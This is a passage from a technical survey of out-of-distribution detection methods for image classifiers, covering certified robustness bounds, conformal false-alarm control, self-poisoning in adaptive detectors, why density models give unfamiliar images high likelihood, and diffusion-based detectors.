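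Meinke and Hein tested CCU's guarantee on images of uniform noise. Around each image they found the largest ball in which CCU provably stays below 11% confidence on CIFAR-10, then searched the ball for the input that best fooled each detector. Outlier exposure, trained with the same OOD images, had an AUROC of 0.988 on the original noise and 0.00 on the altered noise. CCU scored 1.00 on both. On ordinary photographs CCU was slightly worse than outlier exposure, with an AUROC of 0.942 against 0.953 on CIFAR-100 images. Most users need to detect inputs other than noise, and the bound is weak near real images because Gaussian mixtures are too crude to separate one kind of photograph from another.

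### Low confidence around each OOD image

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), which certifies a small neighbourhood of each OOD image. The neighbourhood contains every image that differs from the original by at most ε in each pixel value. For CIFAR-10, ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly visible.

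The bound comes from interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest possible value is 2·0.6 − 3·0.1 = 0.9, and its smallest is 2·0.4 − 3·0.3 = −0.1. After the ReLU, the range is 0 to 0.9, which becomes an input range for the next layer. The ranges at the last layer bound the difference between every pair of logits and therefore the confidence. GOOD trains the network to keep this bound low on OOD images while classifying ID images correctly. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method needs fairly shallow networks.

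ProoD, from Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoids this restriction by certifying only a small separate network. This discriminator estimates D, the probability that an input is ID, and ProoD combines it with an ordinary deep classifier:

p(y | x) = D·p(y | x, ID) + (1 − D)/K.

The confidence is therefore at most 1/K + D·(K − 1)/K. If there are ten classes and interval bounds show that D stays below 0.2 throughout a neighbourhood, the confidence stays below 28% there, whatever the classifier outputs. ProoD also forces the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. As inputs move away from the data, the activations entering that layer grow without limit, so the negative weights drive D to zero and the confidence to 1/K. This second guarantee holds only in the limit, which no actual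 image reaches because pixel values are bounded.

The table compares these detectors with outlier exposure trained on the same OOD images. The attacked AUROC uses the highest confidence an attack found near each OOD image, and the guaranteed AUROC uses the proved upper bound on that confidence. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the two. Outlier exposure has no useful upper bound, so its guaranteed AUROC is 0. The "80%" version of GOOD applies the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of OOD training images. ε is 0.03 for the house numbers and 0.01 elsewhere.

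| ID data / OOD test set | Detector | Ordinary AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0 |
| | GOOD, 100% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| | CCU | 0.930 | 0.233 | 0 |
| | GOOD, 80% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| | GOOD, 100% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| Nine animal groups from ImageNet / flowers | Outlier exposure | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0 |
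| | ProoD's discriminator alone | 0.815 | 0.773 | 0.768 |
| | ProoD | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |

When the ID and OOD images are very different, as with house numbers, the guarantee is strong and ordinary performance barely drops. On CIFAR-10 the drop is large. An ordinary classifier with no OOD training reached an AUROC of 0.843 on CIFAR-100 images, while the fully certified GOOD reached 0.700. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to OOD training images that show CIFAR-10 classes, because the network can keep its confidence low around those images only by lowering it on ID images too. ProoD loses no ordinary AUROC on the flowers, but its guarantee is weaker than its discriminator's. A constant added to the discriminator's output sets this trade-off, and Meinke and colleagues chose it to preserve ordinary performance.

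Some guaranteed AUROCs are below 0.5, the value a random score keeps however an attacker alters the images. The 80% version of GOOD has a guaranteed AUROC of 0.423, although its ordinary AUROC is 0.856. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, ProoD's guaranteed AUROCs on four test sets range from 0.09 to 0.23. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method, including theirs, gives a non-trivial bound on FPR95 under attack. The proofs therefore don't rule out an attacker getting every OOD image accepted at the usual threshold.

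GOOD's training can improve detection even where its guarantee is weak. In separating handwritten letters from the digits it was trained on, GOOD reached an ordinary AUROC of 0.990, compared with 0.927 for outlier exposure, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 0.033. The improvement must come from the training objective's effect on the network, since the guarantee is too weak to explain it.

Each certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of a particular image. Researchers can compute one for any image, and in experiments the bounds stay low on unseen datasets, but no theorem shows that the next OOD image will get a low bound. The certificates limit an error that matters mainly when someone tampers with OOD images within the assumed ε, so they are of little use to a hospital worried about a new scanner.

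### Smoothing a score with random noise

Another way to resist tampering is to score many randomly noised copies of the input and take the median. The Neyman–Pearson lemma can be used to certify how far an attacker can shift this median. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the attacker moves the input by a distance d, the new median lies between the Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ) quantiles of the original noisy scores, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For d = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

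*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses the median without the certificate. Its detector, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of an input. If the median score exceeds the level that 95% of ID inputs reach, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the scores vary less. The bonus is based on the idea that scores fluctuate less around ID inputs than around OOD inputs.

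On CIFAR-10, an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 to raise the scores of OOD images cut the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability to 0.04. With ROSS added, it was 0.53. The results depended heavily on the amount of noise. In tests with another base score, this attack lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.19 with noise of σ = 0.025, from 0.85 to 0.54 at σ = 0.1, and from 0.59 to 0.50 at σ = 0.25. At the highest noise level, the attack had little effect largely because the detector was already close to chance without it.

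The percentile formula gives no useful guarantee at these settings. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is more than 17 times σ = 0.1, so the certified range covers nearly every possible score. The evidence for ROSS's robustness therefore comes from the attacks that Stoica and colleagues tried, which included a weaker adaptive attack on ROSS itself. Such tests can overestimate robustness. Meinke and colleagues retested two detectors trained to withstand attacks and found both much less robust than an earlier paper had claimed.

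### Controlling false alarms with conformal p-values

The second family of guarantees needs no OOD data and works with any score. The developer sets aside n ID inputs for calibration and compares each new input with them. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, gives the standard formula for the conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≤ the new score) / (n + 1).

The detector flags the input if p is at most α, say 5%. This guarantees that the chance of flagging an ID input is at most α if the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The score must also be trained independently of the calibration data.

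With 999 calibration inputs and a 5% level, the detector flags an input if at most 49 calibration scores are at or below its own. If there are no ties, the flagged input's score is among the lowest 50 of the 1,000 combined scores, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, as in the earlier example with 19 inputs. The rate is still 5% if the score is a random number unrelated to the input, but the detector then catches only 5% of OOD inputs, because they are also equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. A perfect score would have the same false-alarm guarantee and catch every OOD input.

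A score can do even worse than random without violating the guarantee. Suppose ID inputs come from N(0,1) and the score is −|x|. At the 5% level, the detector flags roughly the inputs with |x| above 1.96. If the OOD inputs come from N(0,0.1²), this threshold is almost 20 standard deviations from their mean, so the detector catches essentially none of them while its false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

The 5% false-positive rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 inputs, the actual rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points. With only 19 calibration inputs, about one set in seven gives a rate above 10%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) therefore constructs p-values that are valid for the developer's particular calibration set. It also derives a bound on the false-positive rate that holds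 at all thresholds at once, so the developer can look at the scores before choosing a threshold.

Bates and colleagues also prove that ordinary conformal p-values can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. This matters when OOD inputs are rare and false alarms would otherwise far outnumber correct detections. But it can require smaller p-values than the calibration set allows. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 0.001. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 inputs and wants a false discovery rate of 10%. The standard procedure flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values only if all of these are at most 0.0001·k, so it flags either no inputs or at least ten. A single OOD input among the thousand will normally go unflagged, even if the score is perfect.

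### When a detector learns from its own decisions

Exchangeability can fail because the world changes, but a detector can also degrade through its own updates. In the July 2026 preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran studies detectors that keep updating after deployment. One type keeps a dictionary of the inputs that look most OOD and treats later inputs as more likely to be OOD if they resemble its entries. It adds a fixed fraction of every batch to the dictionary, so a batch without OOD inputs adds only ID inputs. Similar ID inputs then look more OOD and are more likely to be added.

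Let ρ be the share of dictionary entries that are actually ID. Balachandran models the expected share of wrong entries among new ones as a + b·ρ, up to a maximum of 1. Here a is the error rate with a clean dictionary and b measures the feedback. He proves that if the dictionary keeps growing, ρ converges to the point where new entries are as impure as existing ones:

ρ* = a/(1 − b), if b < 1 and a < 1 − b.

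Otherwise ρ converges to 1. With a = 0.1, a fifth of the dictionary ends up wrong at b = 0.5, half at b = 0.8, and all of it from b = 0.9 upwards. Balachandran emphasises the threshold b = 1, above which even the smallest a leads to complete poisoning.

He tested this in 96 settings with image, text and document encoders. When OOD inputs made up at most a tenth of the stream and arrived in bursts, the dictionary detector's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of a version that never updated, and more than 90% of its dictionary was ID. When he repeated the test with new random seeds, the gap was 0.114. The false-alarm rate also departed from its nominal 10%, in this case falling towards zero as the detector flagged almost nothing.

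The linear model fits these data closely, but b stayed below 1 in all the experiments. In the individual settings it was between 0.93 and 0.96. Balachandran says that poisoning was complete because a was at least 1 − b, yet his pooled estimates, a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, imply an equilibrium of about 0.91. When only 1% of inputs were OOD, the estimates were a = 0.94 and b = 0.03, so nearly all the damage occurred without feedback. This is because a detector that stores 10% of all inputs when only 1% are OOD must fill at least 90% of its dictionary with ID inputs.

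Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, adds an input to its dictionary only if the input's conformal p-value against a fixed reserve of ID inputs is at most about 0.006. The test doesn't use the dictionary, so past mistakes can't cause new ones. With 1,500 reserve inputs, he proves that the expected number of wrong entries per batch of 64 is at most about 0.62 for 95% of possible reserves. In the main experiments, at most 11.1% of the dictionary was wrong. WARDEN ranks inputs by the fixed detector's score, so the two have the same AUROC. The dictionary can trigger extra flags, but these did not raise the median detection rate. Giving the whole false-alarm budget to the fixed score detected 11 percentage points more OOD inputs, so not updating at all worked better in these experiments.

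Like the random score, WARDEN can stay within its false-alarm limit while detecting few OOD inputs. In an attack on WARDEN, Balachandran moved the features of each OOD input 90% of the way towards its nearest ID neighbour in the reserve. The detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, while the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit, at 4.5%.

A detector that never updates can have the wrong threshold too. When Balachandran calibrated the fixed detector on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate, the actual rate on new ID inputs was 19.4%. At least part of the gap probably arises because the network or the score was fitted to the training data, which breaks the independence condition. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift between training and test data, but many of his settings use standard benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, whose training and test images come from the same source. Calibrating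 on held-out ID data gave a rate of 10.0%, and developers can often set such data aside before training.

Balachandran proposes CDC (certified decontaminated calibration), which resets the threshold using the unlabelled stream. CDC first estimates an upper limit on the share of OOD inputs. If that limit is 5% and the target false-alarm rate is 10%, it flags at most 9.5% of the stream. Even if every flagged input were ID, that would be no more than 10% of the ID inputs. CDC also lowers the flagged share slightly to allow for sampling error. The theorem requires that inputs be drawn independently from a fixed mixture and that the estimated limit be no lower than the true OOD share. No one can verify the limit without labels, because ID inputs that have become more unusual look the same as OOD inputs that resemble unusual ID ones. Balachandran proves that, because of this ambiguity, a method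 that keeps false alarms at 10% under drift can't guarantee catching more than 69% of the OOD inputs in the worst case when 5% of inputs are OOD, although a detector with labels would catch all of them.

In 1,695 test runs where the old threshold produced clearly too many false alarms, CDC's rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. It kept a median of about two thirds of the detections that a correctly calibrated threshold would have made. In about half of these runs, OOD inputs arrived in bursts, which violates the independence condition. Balachandran proves a version for bursts, but with bursts of up to 100 inputs in a window of 4,000, its allowance for sampling error is about 40% of the stream. That exceeds the 10% budget, so the proved version would flag nothing. His theorem does not cover the version he tested on bursts, which omits the extra allowance, but that version worked well,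 with a mean false-alarm rate of 4.1%.

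## Density models: a sound intuition that failed

In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed protecting a neural network from unfamiliar inputs by fitting a probability density p(x) to the training inputs and flagging any new input whose density is low. Where the density is low, the training data contain few examples, so the network had little to learn from. The method needs no OOD examples, and one would expect it to improve as density models improve.

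Density models good enough to test this on photographs arrived in the 2010s. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates images from hidden variables and gives an approximate density. A flow, such as Glow, passes an image x through an invertible function f whose output follows a standard Gaussian distribution, which gives an exact density:

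log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

Here p_z is the Gaussian density, and the second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

### House numbers that outrank photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick et al. (2018) tested the proposal on pairs of datasets that look nothing alike. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so lower figures mean higher density.

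| Glow trained on | ID test images | OOD test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, photographs of house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

In both cases the OOD images had the higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The model's geometric mean density for house-number images was therefore about 2^3300 times that for photographs of the kind it was trained on.

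PixelCNN and VAEs behaved the same way. A Glow trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces, and one trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to house numbers and both CIFAR datasets than to ImageNet. A Glow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, so the effect runs in one direction only. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

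Detecting OOD data by low density is therefore much worse than guessing on some pairs of datasets. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) lists an AUROC of 0.091 for the likelihood of a diffusion model, a newer type of generative model, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data. When the two datasets are swapped, the AUROC is 0.990.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term in Glow's formula, because it raised the density of house numbers. They retrained Glow so that the term was the same for every image, and house numbers still had the higher density. For this restricted model, they approximated the average difference in log density, assuming that the two datasets have the same mean. The result is a sum over the three colour channels of a non-negative weight times the amount by which the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN. These amounts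 are all positive (12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 in the paper's units), so the approximation gives house numbers the higher average log density whatever the model's parameters are.

The house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, so they lie closer to the peak of the density. The section on theorems described the same situation with a narrow Gaussian inside a wide one. The approximation is crude and covers only the restricted Glow, but it predicts that moving every pixel towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, should raise the density. The researchers tested this, and the density rose for both datasets.

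### High density where no samples fall

Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that none of this is paradoxical. They say Bishop's reasoning confuses low density with a lack of samples, when in high dimensions a region of low density can still contain many samples.

In a standard Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions, the log density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. At the origin, ‖x‖² is zero. For a random sample, it is the sum of 100 squared coordinates that each average 1, so it is typically close to 100. The log density is therefore about 50 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher at the origin than at a typical sample, which means the density is about 5 × 10²¹ times higher. Yet nearly all samples lie at a distance between 8 and 12 from the origin, and the chance that one falls within a distance of 5 is about 10⁻¹⁵. Density is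 probability per unit of volume, and the region around the origin has so little volume that it has almost no probability despite its much higher density.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, make the same point with a standard identity. For data from any source Q,

average log density under the model = −(entropy of Q) − KL(Q ‖ model).

Entropy measures how unpredictable the data are, and the KL divergence measures how badly the model fits them, with zero for a perfect fit. A simple dataset can have a high average density despite a bad fit because its entropy is low.

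Published figures for Glow allow a rough check. A Glow trained on house numbers needs 2.057 bits per value for new house numbers. Because the KL divergence cannot be negative, the entropy of house numbers is at most that figure. The CIFAR-10 model needs 2.389 bits per value for house numbers, so misfit must account for at least 0.332 bits per value, or about 1,020 bits per image. The model fits house numbers badly, but the total alone does not show this. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's explanation for why it does not is that photographs have greater entropy, though they did not measure entropy and KL divergence separately, and entropy is hard to estimate for images.

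The typicality test, proposed in 2019 as a fix, follows from the Gaussian example. It flags inputs whose log density is far above or below the ID average. In 100 dimensions, the log density of a random sample has a standard deviation of about 7 nats, so the origin, 50 nats above the average, is an obvious outlier.

However, the test passes any input whose log density is typical. The point (10, 0, 0, …, 0) has ‖x‖² = 100, exactly the average, so it gets the best possible typicality score even though its first coordinate is ten standard deviations from the mean. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem warn more generally that the test accounts for the entropy of the ID data but not that of the incoming data. In Barkley and colleagues' comparison, typicality has an AUROC of 0.870 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but only 0.634 for CelebA against CIFAR-10.

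### Density depends on the coordinates

A second diagnosis, which applies in any number of dimensions, is that density rankings depend on which variables describe the data. For example, a factory might make square tiles with sides of up to one metre, where the side length x has density 1.5√x. A tile with a 25 cm side has density 0.75 and one with a 1 m side has density 1.5, so the small tile looks more anomalous. If the factory records areas instead, changing the variable from x to x² divides the density at each point by 2x, the rate at which area grows with side length. The small tile then has density 1.5 and the large one 0.75, so the ranking reverses even though the tiles and their frequencies are the same. If the factory recorded x^1.5, the density would be 1 everywhere and no tile would look more anomalous than another.

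*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) proves that this freedom is nearly unlimited. Under mild conditions, for any continuous score bounded below by a positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates after which each input's density equals its score. The typicality test also fails in coordinates that make the density uniform, because every input then has the average log density. Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions some change of coordinates swaps the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

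Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a detector based on density alone relies on an unstated assumption about the representation. They regard it as a basic principle that, with unlimited data, whether an object is anomalous should not depend on how it was recorded. Such a detector violates this principle. Pixel values are one arbitrary record among many, and they depend on the sensor, the lens and the image processing.

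The likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) obeys the principle because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. Using density alone assumes a uniform out-distribution, as explained earlier. A distribution that is uniform over side lengths is not uniform over areas, so the developer's choice of coordinates determines the out-distribution.

The proof rules out a guarantee that density will work, but it doesn't predict failure in any particular case. It would still hold if density worked perfectly on every pair of image datasets in pixel coordinates. The variance analysis by Nalisnick and colleagues explains more because it predicts which datasets should receive higher likelihoods, and by roughly how much.

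### Errors in the fitted models

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath disagree with both diagnoses. They argue, according to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, that the models most likely fit the data badly. Presumably no image is both a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number. If so, the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero on every house number, and a perfect model would flag them all. Real models don't, so they must have learned the density incorrectly.

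Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of the premise. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs makes their density positive everywhere, so the two datasets overlap. But this overlap is too slight to give the house numbers a density close to that of the photographs. Suppose pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 255, and a house number is at a distance of at least 5 from every noise-free photograph. A perfect model would still give the house number a log density hundreds of thousands of nats below that of an ordinary noisy photograph. For datasets this different, the intuition behind Bishop's proposal is sound if the model is perfect.

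The difficulty is that the model must be almost perfect. Suppose we move 0.1% of a perfect CIFAR-10 model's probability to the Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on house numbers. The average photograph's log-likelihood falls by at most 0.0014 bits per image, and only one generated image in a thousand is a house number, so neither test scores nor samples would reveal a problem. But the density of a house number is now at least a thousandth of what that Glow gives it. Dividing the density by a thousand adds ten bits to the negative log-likelihood, or 0.003 bits per pixel value, so house numbers average at most 2.060 bits per pixel value. If the true entropy of the photographs is above that figure, the model gives house numbers a higher log-likelihood on average than photographs.

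The first and third diagnoses can therefore explain the failure together. A bad fit can be the cause even if it misplaces only a thousandth of the probability, because density isn't probability. Maximum-likelihood training does little to prevent this, since it evaluates the model only on training images, and misplacing so little probability barely lowers their likelihood. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite two studies suggesting that probability ends up in the wrong place because flows and convolutional models learn generic, low-level image features, which house numbers share with photographs.

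More training can make detection worse, which a bad fit alone would not explain. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood to detect traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.631 after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) to 0.550 after the full 250. Stopping early doesn't fix the original failure, however. Nalisnick and colleagues tracked their Glow throughout training, and it never gave photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

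Most of Montazeran and Köthe's evidence concerns a different score. They compute the gradient of the log density at an input with respect to the model's parameters, and check whether its size in each layer is normal for ID data. A fixed change of coordinates adds a term to the log density that doesn't involve the parameters, so the gradient stays the same and Le Lan and Dinh's objection doesn't apply. The table gives AUROCs for single images.

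| ID data / OOD data | Partially trained (epochs) | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN / ImageNet32 | 0.983 (10) | 0.909 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.977 (10) | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.865 (100) | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.541 (100) | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 / ImageNet32 | 0.589 (100) | 0.700 |
| ImageNet32 / SVHN | 0.895 (40) | 0.999 |

Partial training does better in the first four comparisons and clearly worse in the last two. Across all the experiments, the reported stopping point ranges from 1 to 150 epochs, depending on the training set and on whether the detector evaluates images one at a time or in groups of five. A developer without OOD data would have trouble choosing when to stop training.

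Montazeran and Köthe explain the likelihood result with an argument from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. Suppose the ID density p(x) and the OOD density q(x) overlap. A model whose density was proportional to p(x)/q(x) would rank inputs by the likelihood ratio and could detect OOD inputs better than a perfect model of p(x). Improving a model's image generation can therefore make it worse at OOD detection.

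### Likelihood ratios and their stand-ins

Most fixes for density-based detection divide p(x) by a second density. Zhang and Wischik argue that this is principled rather than ad hoc, because the likelihood ratio is the optimal score by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They show that methods with quite different rationales all take this form and differ only in what they substitute for the unknown out-distribution.

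| Method | Stand-in out-distribution |
|---|---|
| Plain density | a constant |
| Input complexity | proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the image's compressed size in bits |
| Background model | a density model trained on randomly altered ID images |
| Local features | a model of ID images that sees only small patches |
| Auxiliary data | a density model trained on a large, varied image collection |

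The background method assumes that an image's density is the product of a density for its object and a density for its background. Random alterations destroy the object but preserve the statistics of the background, so the background density should cancel in the ratio, leaving the object density.

Input complexity compensates for the high densities of simple images by adding an image's compressed size to its log density. Under Glow, the average base-2 log density is about −10,640 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and −7,340 for a house number. Suppose the photograph compresses to 18,000 bits and the house number to 12,000. The corrected scores are then 7,360 and 4,660, so the photograph ranks higher.

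Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer a reason why such ratios should work. The average log density under each model includes the entropy of the incoming data, so subtracting one average from the other cancels the entropy. The difference measures how much better the first model fits the data than the second.

However, the lemma applies only to the true out-distribution, not to a stand-in. Nearly any score s(x) can also be written as a likelihood ratio, so having that form does not in itself set a score apart. If q(x) is proportional to p(x)·exp(−s(x)), then p(x)/q(x) ranks inputs exactly as s(x) does. For example, the brightness of the top-left pixel is an absurd OOD score, but thresholding it is the optimal test for telling ID images from a version of the same distribution in which images where that pixel is dark are more common.

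Zhang and Wischik use this construction for a detector that flags inputs with high entropy in the classifier's predicted labels. They multiply the ID density by the exponential of that entropy and call the result a stand-in out-distribution. They say they know of no work on what this distribution looks like, and they leave open how well a stand-in generalises to other kinds of OOD data. So their framework is useful for identifying the assumption behind each method, but it cannot show that any of these assumptions is right.

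Experiments suggest that some stand-ins generalise badly. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports these AUROCs for a VAE trained on FashionMNIST:

| OOD images | Plain density | Background ratio | Input complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
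| LSUN scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Both repairs fix the failure on digits that prompted them. But the background ratio can barely detect house numbers, and input complexity drops to chance on scenes and noise. Plain density had detected all of these almost perfectly. Noise is hard to compress, so the complexity correction raises its score.

Barkley and colleagues' comparison shows an even sharper reversal with a diffusion model's likelihoods. The complexity correction raises the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.921 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but lowers it from 0.990 to 0.080 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. It replaces a bias towards simple images with a bias towards complex ones. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, likewise found that detectors trained with altered copies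 of ID images as stand-in outliers fail on certain OOD datasets.

The likelihood ratio is therefore better justified than plain density only when there is reason to expect OOD inputs to resemble the stand-in. If a factory's cameras sometimes lose focus, its engineers can model blurred images and expect the ratio to detect them. A developer who uses a compression program as the stand-in is guessing what OOD inputs will look like.

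### Diffusion-based detectors

More recent detectors use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The noise that a model predicts can be used to calculate the gradient of the log density of noisy images, which points in the direction where density rises fastest. A detector can therefore measure how the density changes around an input, as well as the density itself.

SCOPED, the method of Barkley and colleagues, uses the ratio

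T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / [−tr ∇² log p(x)].

The numerator is the squared steepness of the log density at x, and the denominator is its curvature, summed over all directions. For samples from p, these two quantities have the same average. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, T(x) equals ‖x‖²/100, which is close to 1 for typical samples and 0 at the origin. It is also 1 at (10, 0, 0, …, 0), so SCOPED, like the typicality test, cannot distinguish this point from a typical sample.

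In practice T isn't always near 1 on ID data. Barkley and colleagues therefore compute T for ID examples, estimate how those values are distributed, and flag inputs whose T is unusual under that distribution. For images they do this at two noise levels and keep the more anomalous result. The method needs two ordinary passes through the network and two derivative computations, while the diffusion likelihood needs 1,000 passes.

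The derivation assumes that p is the density of the ID data. In the image experiments it usually isn't, because the same model, trained on the faces of CelebA, is used for every pair of datasets. When CIFAR-10 is the ID data, the theory therefore doesn't predict T for its images. The detector can still succeed if T, computed under a model of faces, happens to differ between CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers, but whether it does is an empirical question.

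The table compares SCOPED with the older methods and with DiffPath, a 2024 detector that uses the same CelebA model and follows an image along the whole denoising path. Barkley and colleagues took all figures except their own from the DiffPath paper. The average covers nine pairs of datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
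| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.990 | 0.814 | 0.521 | 0.652 |
| Input complexity, diffusion | 0.921 | 0.080 | 0.485 | 0.519 | 0.459 |
| Background ratio, Glow | 0.064 | 0.819 | 0.323 | 0.520 | 0.524 |
| Typicality | 0.870 | 0.970 | 0.634 | 0.548 | 0.832 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.939 | 0.998 | 0.590 | 0.918 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | 0.971 | 0.925 | 0.477 | 0.892 |

Input complexity scores lower on average than the plain likelihood it was meant to correct. The two methods that examine the shape of the density avoid the worst failures, and typicality also does fairly well. All three can flag an input for unusually high or unusually low values, so a simple OOD image doesn't pass as in-distribution just because it is simple.

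*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) separates the detector from the ID density even further. Its method, UFCOD, also uses a diffusion model trained only on CelebA. UFCOD adds noise to an image at many levels and records the total squared size of the predicted noise and the total squared change in the prediction from one level to the next. It then compares these two numbers with those of about 100 ID images. Its average AUROC over twelve pairs is 0.937, compared with 0.931 for DiffPath.

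Li and colleagues support the method with a proposition that both numbers are larger on average for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. The proposition assumes that the diffusion model was trained on the ID data, but only four of the twelve pairs meet this condition. When house numbers are the ID data and CelebA faces are the OOD data, the model was trained on CelebA, so the same reasoning would predict smaller numbers for the OOD inputs. UFCOD still scores 0.999 on this pair because it measures distance from the ID examples in any direction, so it doesn't depend on the proposition.

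Small differences in score between these detectors mean little, because reported scores are inconsistent. Li and colleagues report UFCOD's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers as 0.951 in their main table but 0.881 in the text. On the same pair, they report 0.046 for LMD, an earlier diffusion detector, while Barkley and colleagues report 0.992.

No diffusion-based method in either comparison does well on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. UFCOD scores 0.547, and SCOPED would reach 0.768 only if someone chose its noise level using the OOD results. The ordinary classifier in the GOOD experiments, which uses no density model, scores 0.843.

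## Bayesian and evidential uncertainty as OOD detectors

Bayesian neural networks promise to detect OOD inputs without a model of what inputs look like. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the network's weights w. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution p(w) and gives more weight to settings that explain the training data well:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w)·p(w).

This posterior distribution covers many networks. They have to make similar predictions near the training data, but nothing obvious constrains them elsewhere, so one would expect them to disagree there. Their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from randomness in the labels themselves. For example, if a photograph is too blurry to classify, all the networks may agree that it is equally likely to show a cat or a dog.

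D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, question whether functions in the posterior must disagree on out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose there are only two candidate functions, g and h, which differ everywhere, and the data come from g. With enough data, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on g, so almost no disagreement remains, even on inputs unlike any in the training data. Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but those left in the posterior still may not disagree on out-of-distribution inputs.

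### Removing the excuse of approximate inference

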